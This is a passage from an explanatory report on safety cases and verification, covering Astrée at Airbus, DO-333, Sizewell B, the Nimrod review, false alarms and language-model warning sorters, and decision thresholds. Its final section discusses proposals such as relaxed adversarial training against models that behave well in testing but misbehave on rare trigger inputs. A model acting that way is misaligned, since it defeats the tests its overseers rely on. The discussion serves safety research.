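Some of the alarms came from a routine called SYNC. The engineers traced the ranges backwards through the program and found a variable that entered one call of SYNC with a range of about −5,000 to 6,700 and left it with a range of about −1 million to 1.4 million. A second call expanded this to the largest range the number format allows, which set off overflow alarms there and later in the program. To finish analysing a loop, Astrée sometimes replaces a growing range with a much larger one, a step called widening, and it was doing this too often in SYNC. The engineers had no setting to fix this, so Astrée's developers supplied a new version with an option to widen less often, and 327 alarms remained.

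Many of these came from a function that interpolates between values in a table, dividing by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the division is safe. However, Astrée analysed all positions in the table at once and did not track how the two entries were related, so its range for the difference included 0. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position separately, much as splitting the input range settled the two-neuron network. This removed the function's alarms and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11.

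At least two of the 11 were real. In one, the program checks that two input readings are both at least 25 and then divides by their sum. The analysis allows these readings to change at any moment, so both could drop to 0 between the check and the division. Souyris and Delmas describe another in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, where the same program stores 3,090,427,953 in a format that goes up to 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard does not guarantee it, and the paper suggests a way to rewrite the constant.

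Delmas and Souyris report that the number of alarms finally reached zero, but their companion paper says that the number of *false* alarms did. Neither paper explains what happened to the other nine alarms. The difference would matter in a safety case, because a program with no false alarms may still have real ones.

### Why Airbus wanted no alarms left

The engineers could have stopped at 11 alarms and argued by hand that each was harmless. Souyris and Delmas object that this is slow and error-prone, because someone has to read the code backwards from each alarm to work out whether the error can really occur.

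A real alarm can also hide others. Suppose a program writes to position i of an array with four elements, where i can be from 0 to 10, and then divides by x, which equals 1. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division. If i is above 3, the write may overwrite x with 0, and the division then fails. Astrée misses this because it assumes that the program stops at the first error, so after the write it considers only values of i from 0 to 3.

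Any proof Astrée gives about the code after an alarm is therefore conditional, like those that Beyer and colleagues proposed. That code is free of run-time errors if the alarm is false. An engineer who leaves 11 alarms unexamined in 200,000 lines cannot claim that Astrée has proved the rest of the program correct.

Airbus allowed one exception. If no tuning removes a false alarm, the engineer may prove by hand that the error is impossible in the program's real environment. The engineers also tried remedies on short extracts of the program, which Astrée can analyse much faster. Delmas and Souyris warn that an alarm's absence from the extract suggests, but does not prove, that the alarm is false.

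The method makes the customer dependent on the supplier. On a second Airbus program, which reformats data, one false alarm remained after all the tuning the engineers could do, and disappeared only after the developers improved Astrée itself. Any change to a program can also make the analysis too imprecise again, so Delmas and Souyris conclude that suppliers must be prepared to keep adapting the tool. A company that retrains a neural network every few weeks would need such help far more often than Airbus did.

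A result of zero alarms depends on the ranges that engineers enter for the program's inputs, and Souyris and Delmas stress that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. Astrée was also not yet part of Airbus's routine certification work in 2009, when *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, listed it among the techniques that the company was still validating for future use. Until then, Airbus had guarded against run-time errors with coding rules, tests and reviews.

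### What DO-333 asks for

Aviation regulators judge the software in airliners against the standard DO-178C. Its December 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets manufacturers replace some tests with proofs. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises both documents.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that the standard does not allow unsound tools and that the manufacturer must identify and justify every assumption behind a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If the proof concerns the source code, the manufacturer must also show that it still holds for the compiled program.

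Manufacturers who rely on tests must measure how much of the code the tests executed. A proof executes no code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other objectives.

| Objective | What the manufacturer must show | How Airbus met it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has sufficient evidence, and the assumptions are justified | Proved each requirement and verified each assumption |
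| Complete | The requirements specify the behaviour for all inputs and outputs | Automatic checks, then a manual review |
| Dataflow | Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Compared the data flows in the code with the design |
| Extraneous | No code exists without a requirement | Independent manual review for code that can never run |

For extraneous code, DO-333 explicitly calls for review or another non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot justify this with computability theory, which includes Rice's theorem. A formal tool that found all unreachable code would raise too many false alarms to be useful, while a practical tool would miss some, making it unsound and therefore inadmissible. The committee therefore prescribed human review where it could predict that proof would fall short.

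Proofs can also fail unexpectedly. DO-178C accepts either tests or proofs as evidence for a requirement, so a manufacturer that cannot prove that a requirement is met can test it instead. The undecided result does not count towards certification, but it does not prevent it either.

Engineers usually try another tool before they give up on a proof. Engineers at Dassault Aviation used to justify a few hundred assertions about its flight control software by hand. In an experiment, one analyser proved about 85% of them, and a method based on theorem provers proved the rest. This worked only after an expert had added a few assertions to help the tools. The preparation took about a month of one person's time, and Dassault estimates that the method saves about a month on each software release.

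Some testing is still needed even when every proof succeeds. Souyris and colleagues expect DO-178 always to require tests on real hardware, partly because a new aircraft often has new hardware and the tests find its defects too. Manufacturers must also qualify the proof tool by running it on representative cases and checking the results against the expected ones. This exposes a fault only if the cases exercise the faulty part of the tool. It would have exposed the average-pooling fault in auto_LiRPA if one of the cases had contained the right kind of layer.

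#### Use so far

Airbus began replacing unit tests with proofs in 2002, almost a decade before DO-333, and had to agree the approach with the certification authorities. It has used these proofs on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Other manufacturers were slow to follow. In *Formal program verification in avionics certification* (2017), Yannick Moy of AdaCore, a company that sells proof tools, reported that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. Moy blamed a lack of agreement on how to apply it.

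Several organisations have tried to supply the missing guidance. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies three kinds of formal method, including abstract interpretation, on which Astrée is based, to an example flight guidance system. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains how to claim credit for compiled programs.

AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that CompCert, a compiler, was accepted in early 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. AbsInt describes this as the first time a manufacturer can claim certification credit for using a compiler under DO-178C and DO-333. The credit concerns the step from source code to compiled program, so it sets no precedent for handling an analyser's undecided results.

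### Sizewell B and its second protection system

Analysts applied formal methods to existing software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, describes the plant's two different protection systems, which shut the reactor down automatically when conditions reach a safety limit. The primary system runs on computers, and the analysts used a toolset called MALPAS to analyse its software. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, the engineering company Atkins has since chosen MALPAS for Hinkley Point C, a newer British plant, in what will be the largest formal proof yet made with the toolset.

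The analysis was only one part of the evidence. In a 1991 answer to the British Parliament, recorded in Hansard, a minister said that nuclear inspectors would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectors wanted evidence of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product.

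Sizewell B's secondary protection system does not use computers, so it could still shut the reactor down if the analysis missed an error in the primary system's software. Extra copies of the primary system would protect against a broken component but not against a programming error, because every copy would contain the same error and could fail at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and *Verlässliche Systemsoftware* (2024), a TU Dortmund lecture, gives it as the reason Sizewell B has two different systems.

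The lookup table in the hybrid collision-avoidance system takes over only in known ranges of inputs. Nobody can list the conditions in which an undiscovered error in the Sizewell software would matter, so Sizewell's fallback must work without such a list.

A secondary system helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the primary one. Suppose each system fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together on one demand in a million. If a tenth of the primary system's failures have a cause that also disables the secondary one, such as a wrong safety limit in the requirements for both, then both fail on about one demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Proving the software correct against those requirements would not reveal the wrong limit.

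British regulators still favour this arrangement. In its assessment of one recent reactor design, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes a hardwired protection system as up-to-date good practice. In another assessment, ONR found significant shortfalls in the development of a computer-based protection platform. It recorded the shortfalls and a programme of work to address them, and judged that a separate hardware-based system provided adequate diversity. ONR could therefore accept the safety case for that stage of the design without treating the software evidence as complete.

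Sizewell B has open items today. ONR (2025) judged parts of the plant's latest periodic safety review inadequate and recommended that the operator resubmit them. It planned to track the remaining findings as formal regulatory issues and recommended an inspection of progress by January 2028. It found no immediate safety concern that would require a shutdown. This is a separate judgement about the plant, because the inadequate paperwork does not establish whether such a concern exists.

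### Deciding on each finding

Safety assessors call the decision on an individual finding "sentencing". Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, gives an example from the British consultancy Adelard, which examined modules of a widely used industrial control system. A bug-finding tool reported 2,462 possible defects. The analysts judged 95 of them significant, merged these into 13 issues, and made 8 recommendations.

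One of the defects involved a clock that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which the processor copies in two 16-bit halves. If the clock advances between the two copies at the wrong moment, the program records a start time about 65 seconds too late. Stroud calculates that, at one reading per second, this would happen about once in 20 years on a single device, so tests would be very unlikely to reveal it. A site with 60 devices could expect it every four months.

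Adelard's analysts dismissed 2,367 findings by human judgement, the method Airbus wanted to avoid. They had a more modest aim, which was to find remaining faults in existing software rather than prove that there were none.

When nuclear engineers buy a device, its manufacturer may be unable to supply all the evidence they want. In *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, Kuball (2024) explains how EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, handles this. One team assesses how the manufacturer developed the software, while independent checks of the finished device provide separate evidence. If the assessment finds gaps, the engineers choose "compensating activities", such as extra tests or static analysis of the code, according to what is missing.

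One of EDF's devices had to raise an alarm if the strain on a component changed by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. In random tests, it missed some changes just beyond the limit. The engineers found an undocumented feature that rounded the time setting down to a multiple of 5 seconds, so the device was using 5 seconds instead of 7. They changed the configuration and ran a fresh set of tests, which produced no failures.

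The same project tested a second device, which displays the alarms. It took longer than expected to restart after a power cut and to respond, and its output flashed when an input changed. The engineers discussed these results with the manufacturer, accepted them without a correction to the device, and added them to the operating instructions for its users.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot duct, most probably after a tank overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

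The aircraft had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the review's executive summary. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The duct fire hazard (H73 in the safety case) was both open and unclassified, so the two groups overlap. For many of these hazards, the documents only vaguely recommended further work.

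The review found that BAE Systems gave its customer and QinetiQ the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ then approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that QinetiQ signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

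The Ministry's project team later assessed the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable", which the review says it plainly was not. In one respect this was worse than leaving the hazard open, because an open entry would have shown the next reader that the assessment was unfinished, while the new label gave no reason to look again.

The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. It criticised all three organisations, as well as years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the Ministry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* reproduces the text in which BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures.

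The review also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record of safe flight justifies a high prior, but the early years were weak evidence about the risk in 2006, because the manufacturer had added the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the air force had been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings, including repeated fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished.

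### What happened to the items nobody could close

The four approaches differ most in what the system's approval was based on after a first attempt to resolve an item had failed.

| Practice | Unsettled item | What the engineers did | What approval then rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus and Astrée | An alarm that tuning did not remove | Had the tool improved, or proved by hand that the error was impossible | The improved proof or the manual one |
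| DO-333 | A requirement without a proof | Tested or reviewed it | How thorough the tests or review were |
| British nuclear power | A shortfall in the evidence for software | Recorded it, added tests or further work, and provided a different backup system | The extra evidence and the independence of the backup |
| Nimrod | A fire hazard without a proper assessment | Classed it as tolerable | The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway |

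A large number of open items does not by itself indicate a bad safety case. Airbus started with 467 alarms, and a careful team may record more open hazards than a careless one because it searches more thoroughly. The Nimrod figures were damning because the work was supposed to be complete and the people approving it did not know the figures.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety. According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The Ministry's current procedure, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, requires every project to keep a live record of its hazards that includes each decision, its date and the reason for it. Under that rule, whoever classed H73 as tolerable would have had to write down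 a reason that someone else could check.

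## What false alarms cost and when to accept a model anyway

False alarms take up reviewers' time, keep safe systems out of use, and lead developers to choose systems that are easier to prove safe but perform worse. Anyone deciding what to do with a model after a failed check has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm an unsafe model could do.

### The time reviewers spend

Most of the evidence about reviewers' time concerns static analysis tools, which examine a program's code without running it and warn about possible defects. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 warnings about three common kinds of defect from one such tool, used on advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of these warnings, 328 (76%) were false alarms. If the warnings they left out are included, many of which lacked the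 surrounding code, the share rises above 90%.

A developer at Tencent needs about 10 minutes to examine a warning, and a second reviewer re-examines each one that the developer considers false. At 20 minutes each, the 328 false alarms took about 109 hours. This figure is rough because the times come from interviews with five people.

Other studies report similar shares. *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings* (Guo, Tan and colleagues) cites rates from 30% to 100%, and *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 96% of warnings were false. Developers want far fewer false alarms. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked 375 Microsoft developers for the largest share they would tolerate. Of these developers, 90% would accept a share of 5%, 47%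 would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%.

Many developers respond to false alarms by skimming the reports. A 2025 review by Umann and Porkoláb, *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?*, cites a survey in which developers examined only 65% of reports in detail. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 14 of whom complained about the tools' output. One said that seeing a long list made him think "ehhh forget this".

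The evidence that false alarms make people abandon the tools is weaker. Christakis and Bird conclude that high false alarm rates lead to disuse, but only 9% of their respondents had stopped using analysers. The main reasons they gave were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and the lack of a suitable tool.

#### How false alarms pile up

Chou (2005) points out in *False positives over time* that developers fix real defects but tend to leave false alarms in the code. Suppose a first scan returns 100 warnings, half of them real. The developers fix the 50 defects and leave the 50 false alarms. A month later, new code adds 10 warnings, again half of them real. The list now has 60 warnings, of which 55, or 92%, are false, although the tool is as good as before. Airbus avoided such a backlog by requiring that no alarms remain.

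Engineers can also mark a warning as reviewed so that it doesn't reappear. This works because the warning is tied to a particular line of code. An undecided check on a neural network has no such line, so engineers have to settle it again each time they retrain the network.

Running several bug finders produces more false alarms than running one. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four security tools on a benchmark of small Java programs, 1,325 of which had no vulnerability. CodeQL flagged 68% of these harmless programs, and 98% were flagged by at least one of the four tools. An extra verifier can settle a property with a single proof, but bug finders return no proofs, so a cautious reviewer reads every warning from every tool.

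Some false alarms come from ordinary bugs in the tool. Cui and colleagues examined 350 errors that the makers of three analysers had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 270 were false alarms and 80 were missed defects. The most common cause was a language feature or library that the tool did not handle. This doesn't prove that false alarms are more common than missed defects, since users see every false alarm but may never learn of a missed defect.

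Buyers can seldom find out how well a tool performs. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that 43 papers reported the share of warnings that were real, and only 9 reported the share of safe code that drew a warning. The second share is 1 − c, where c is the pass rate on safe models. Buyers need it to work out how much a warning should lower their confidence.

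### Language models that sort warnings

Several teams have tried having a language model read the warnings and dismiss the false ones. At Tencent, this cost at most 12 cents and took at most two minutes per warning. The table shows how many false alarms such systems removed and how many real defects they also dismissed.

| Study | System and model | False alarms removed | Real defects dismissed |
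|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% of 328 | 25% of 105 |
| Du and colleagues | LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% of 328 | 12% of 105 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | OpenHands, GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | OpenHands, DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, Java | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 28 | 5 of 19 |
| Xiong and Zhang, C and C++ | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

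The results vary too much for an engineer to assume that a sorter will perform on her code as it did in a study. The same system with the same model dismissed 5 of 19 real vulnerabilities in Java programs and 1 of 28 in C and C++. Even the DeepSeek result of none dismissed out of 19 is compatible with a true dismissal rate of up to about 15%.

More context does not always help a language model separate real vulnerabilities from false alarms. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) tested ways to filter 848 possible vulnerabilities in add-on packages for AI agents. A language model given a few lines around the suspicious code kept 90.5% of the real vulnerabilities, but one given the whole function kept only 63.5%. A fixed rule that dismissed two harmless coding patterns kept 99.7% but left more false alarms.

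#### Why sorting gives up soundness

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that confirming a defect takes one run of the program that triggers it, while dismissing a warning requires showing that no possible run does. A language model can give a plausible reason to believe this, but that doesn't prove it.

One example is a driver in the Android version of the Linux kernel. The driver rejects any number above 16, then uses the number as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The code looks safe, and both a language model and human reviewers had dismissed the warning about it. But the number is a 64-bit value that an attacker can choose. If the attacker sends −(2³² − 17), it passes the test because it is negative. The driver then copies it into a 32-bit variable, where it becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end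 of the array.

If a language model can dismiss a sound analyser's warnings, an empty warning list no longer proves that the code is free of the errors the analyser checks for. Most of the tools in these studies were never sound, so their users had no such proof to begin with, but an engineer who filtered Astrée's warnings this way would lose it. She could still use a language model to rank the warnings, provided that someone eventually resolves every one.

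Li and colleagues built Evident, a system that dismisses a warning only if an analyser rules the error out. A language model writes a small program, called a harness, that contains the relevant code and sets up the data it needs. The model may not choose values for the numeric inputs, which must cover their full range. Frama-C/Eva, which over-approximates as Astrée does, then analyses the harness. Li and colleagues compared Evident with systems that let the model decide whether to dismiss a warning, testing them all with GPT-5.5 on 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs.

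| System | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Evident | 102 | 0 |

Evident is not fully sound either. Its proof covers the harness, which may leave out the runs that trigger the bug. Evident checks for common mistakes of this kind but cannot rule out all of them. It dismissed none of 40 real bugs, but the true rate of wrongful dismissal could still be about 7%. The test was also favourable, because the researchers had debugged the checks on the same 200 warnings and 39 of the 40 bugs came from one detector. The restrictions do matter, though. When the researchers removed the checks and let the model choose the inputs, the system dismissed 9 real bugs.

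Accuracy, the usual measure, counts a dismissed bug and a leftover false alarm as equally bad. By that measure, Evident is the worst of the four systems, with 71% of the warnings classified correctly against 76.5% for BugLens. In the Tencent study, a sorter that dismissed every warning scored 76%.

A better comparison weighs the extra review time against the bugs saved. Evident leaves 25 more false alarms than BugLens for people to review, plus the 14 bugs that BugLens dismissed. At 20 minutes each, these 39 extra reviews take 13 hours, or slightly less than an hour for each bug saved, which is little time to spend on a bug in an operating system's kernel.

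None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may dismiss fewer real defects. A lower error rate would make the sorter more useful, but its verdicts still would not be proofs. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the kernel example shows, so a safety case that relies on people to dismiss warnings needs an error rate for them too.

### The loss from withholding a safe model

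When a regulator refuses a safe model, people lose whatever benefit it would have had over the system they use instead. In the hybrid collision-avoidance design they lose very little, because the lookup table does the same job wherever the network is not approved. But if a small drone's computer cannot hold the table, refusing the network leaves the drone without collision avoidance.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet of these drones has 10 collisions a year without the network, would have 2 with a safe network, and would have 82 with an unsafe one. Refusing a safe network then adds 8 collisions a year, and accepting an unsafe one adds 72. Either mistake adds collisions, so refusing the network is not automatically the cautious choice.

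Wrongly approving a network is more visible than wrongly refusing one. After a collision, investigators can trace the fault to an approved network and whoever approved it, but nobody can identify the particular collisions that a refused network would have prevented. A regulator who is blamed only for accidents therefore has a reason to refuse too often, while a developer who earns money only from approved models has a reason to accept too often.

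The loss also depends on how long the refusal lasts. If three more months of work would settle the undecided property, refusing a safe network until then leads to 2 collisions rather than 8.

### What developers give up to pass

Developers can reduce false alarms by training a network that is easier to verify. In ordinary adversarial training, an attack program alters each training picture to cause a mistake, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. Certified training uses computed bounds on the network's worst possible output, so it also penalises the network for outputs that the bounds allow but the network could never produce.

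Training a network to pass a check can make the network wrong, as the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows. Interval arithmetic gives it a bound of 2, so a check that y is at most 1.5 fails. This is a false alarm, because the network already meets the limit. Training can lower the bound to 1.5 by multiplying the output by 0.75. The check then passes, but the network no longer computes the absolute value of x, and its output is 25% too small for every input except 0.

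De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that certified training costs both accuracy on unaltered pictures and resistance to actual attacks, compared with adversarial training. The best current methods mix the two. If z is the margin by which the right answer wins on an attacked picture, and z̲ is the computed lower bound on that margin, the network trains on

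(1 − α)z + αz̲.

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, setting it to 1 gives training on the bounds alone, and values in between trade accuracy for ease of proof. De Palma improves this tradeoff by also training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The resulting networks are much easier to certify than the one they imitate, but certified networks in general still balance accuracy and robustness less well than adversarially trained ones.

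#### When the certified network is less safe

Whether the certified network is safer in use depends on how often someone attacks it. Suppose it classifies 55% of unaltered pictures correctly and 35% under the worst attack. The 35% is close to the better certified accuracy that Ladner and colleagues report, and the 55% is only for illustration. Suppose also that an adversarially trained network classifies 80% of unaltered pictures correctly but, in the worst case, an attacker can defeat it on every picture.

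Let t be the share of pictures that an attacker has altered. The adversarially trained network makes mistakes on 20% of the unaltered pictures and all of the altered ones, so its error rate is

0.20(1 − t) + t.

The certified network's error rate is 0.45(1 − t) + 0.65t, where t is the share of inputs that are attacked. It equals the uncertified network's error rate when t is about 42%. Below that, the certified network makes more mistakes, even though the uncertified one has no protection against the attacker. If a mistake under attack does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the two networks do equal harm when t is 12.5%.

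Attackers will rarely target a car's camera, so on these figures the certified network would be the more dangerous choice there. Malware filters are under constant attack, so for them the proofs could be worth the lost accuracy.

*CTBENCH*, by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), reports that certified networks share many of their mistakes, so a second one makes a poor backup for the first. But it also reports that certified training may improve performance on inputs unlike the training data, which would favour the certified network in unfamiliar conditions.

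### The decision threshold

Let q be the probability that a model is unsafe, L the loss from accepting an unsafe model, and B the loss from rejecting a safe one. Accepting the model has an expected loss of qL, and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − q)B. Accepting is better when

qL < (1 − q)B, which means q < B/(B + L).

In the drone example, L is 72 collisions and B is 8, so L = 9B and the threshold is 10%. In the earlier calculation of confidence, q was 16% after the network failed the crude verifier's check, so the regulator should reject the network. When a search for counterexamples had also found nothing, q was 3.6%, so she should accept it. If L were 99B, the threshold would be 1% and she should reject the network in both cases.

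Counting models gives the same answer. The crude verifier failed on 540 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. Rejecting all of them would cause 540 × 8 = 4,320 collisions and prevent 100 × 72 = 7,200. With the search, 540 safe models and 20 unsafe ones remained undecided. Rejecting those would still cause 4,320 collisions but prevent only 20 × 72 = 1,440.

Under the rule, the regulator must accept or reject the model for good. Suppose she can instead wait three months for work that is certain to settle the question. At a q of 16%, the expected losses over the first year are 11.5 collisions for accepting, 6.7 for rejecting and 1.7 for waiting. At 3.6%, they are 2.6, 7.7 and 1.9. Waiting is best in both cases, even though under the rule she would accept the model at 3.6%. If the work took six months, the expected loss from waiting at 3.6% would be 3.9 collisions, more than the 2.6 from accepting,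 so she should accept the model at once.

Uncertainty about the losses can matter more than uncertainty about the check. If L could be anywhere between 9B and 99B, the threshold lies between 1% and 10%, and a model with a q of 3.6% could be above or below it. A better estimate of the harm might help her more than a better verifier. She could also reduce L, for instance by approving the network for only a few drones over empty land.

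The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a developer would lose all of B if the regulator rejected a safe model but would bear only a tenth of L if an unsafe one caused harm. With L = 9B, the developer would accept a model with a probability of being unsafe of up to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Even a developer who followed the rule honestly could therefore release a model that is more likely than not to be unsafe. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone accountable for all of L.

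For irrecoverable harms, L may be so large or so uncertain that the formula gives no usable threshold. It then shows only that q would have to be extremely small, and a check that ends undecided can rarely support that claim.

### How competitions price a wrong answer

A verifier's developers face a similar choice when the tool has not quite finished a proof. They can have it answer "proved" anyway or admit that the property is undecided. With the verification competition's scores of 10 for a correct answer, 0 for an undecided one and −150 for a wrong one, and a chance of error e, answering pays only when

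10(1 − e) − 150e > 0,

so e must be below 6.25%. This is the same rule with L = 15B. Ladner and colleagues note that the organisers have increased the penalty since 2022. NIST's rule of disqualifying a tool for a single incorrect finding was stricter still.

The −150 penalty is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the organisers can usually apply it only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. If only half of the wrong proofs are caught this way and the rest earn 10 points, answering gains points on average as long as e is below 12.5%. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples, such as SoundnessBench, strengthen the deterrent because the organisers already have the counterexamples.

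A wrong answer also loses a tool more scaled points on a smaller benchmark, because the organisers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. The tool loses 7.5 points if the best tool earned 2,000 raw points, and 75 if the best tool earned 200.

The competition deducts the same 150 points for a false proof and for a false report of a violation. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but a safety engineer would want a larger penalty for a false proof, because it can put an unsafe system into service. She can discover a false violation by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

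### Whether costs belong in the claim

The threshold determines what to do with a model. It is harder to say whether the consequences of a mistake should also affect what the safety case claims about the model.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, an engineer who writes "this network is safe" has already weighed those consequences, even if she doesn't say so.

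Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. The people who act on those probabilities can then weigh the consequences. This suits a safety case with several readers. Suppose an airline and a maker of farm drones consider the same network, which has a 3.6% chance of being unsafe. If L is 99B for the airline and 9B for the drone maker, the airline should reject the network and the drone maker should accept it. Reporting the 3.6% lets each of them make that decision, whereas reporting only "safe" or "unsafe" would mislead one of them.

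Rudner had anticipated this reply. Stating a probability means accepting that the evidence supports that number, which also takes judgement. An engineer decides how long to run the verifier, which past models to compare with and when to stop searching for counterexamples. She will reasonably work harder on an airliner than on a toy, so the consequences of a mistake affect the number before any reader sees it.

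That is true, but costs can affect how much evidence she collects without affecting how she reports it. If a delay would be expensive, she may have good reason to stop the verifier after an hour. She still has no reason to describe an undecided property as proved, because the expense is not evidence about what the network does. Jeffrey's position is therefore better for a claim about a property, provided she reports the choices behind the number.

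The top-level claim of a safety case, by contrast, states that the system is *acceptably* safe for a stated use, and nobody can judge what is acceptable without considering the losses from both rejecting a safe system and accepting an unsafe one. The author should state those losses openly in the claim. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a model became acceptable because the evidence improved or because someone raised the threshold.

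## Frontier AI models and tests meant to rule out danger

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also have to decide whether to run a system they cannot prove safe. Formal verification covers very little of what these models do, so developers rely mainly on tests. Many of these tests resemble a sound but incomplete check, because one result rules out a danger and the other does not settle whether the danger exists.

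### How far sound checks reach

Language models are transformers, which are hard to verify even at small sizes. The two vision transformers that the 2026 competition's winner had so much trouble verifying had about 70,000 parameters each, and a large language model has billions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can also take about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ forms, too many to check one by one. Even a perfect verifier would need a property to prove, and nobody can write down the set of answers that would help a novice build a weapon, just as nobody could define a pedestrian for the makers of self-driving cars.

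Some early proposals tried to account for inputs that developers cannot produce. A model might behave well on everything its developers try and misbehave only when it sees, say, the prime factors of a number too large for them to factor. The developers can still describe that input. In the 2019 essay *Worst-case guarantees*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed letting an adversary search over such descriptions instead of actual inputs. If the descriptions cover every input the model could receive, a model that behaves acceptably on all of them behaves acceptably in use. The descriptions over-approximate the possible inputs, so training may respond to a false alarm by penalising the model for its behaviour in a situation that can never occur.

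Evan Hubinger developed the idea the same year in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The penalty in Hubinger's version is the estimated chance of unacceptable behaviour on the described inputs, multiplied by the estimated chance of meeting such an input in use. Neither essay reported an experiment. The method needs a way to work out how a model would act on an input that nobody has written down, and Hubinger looked to research on the inner workings of networks for one. If the prediction of the model's behaviour is only an estimate, the check is no longer sound.

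In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an understanding of models' inner workings to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The models were transformers with a single attention layer, trained to pick the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof relies on an account of how the model finds the largest number, but it establishes only a lower bound.

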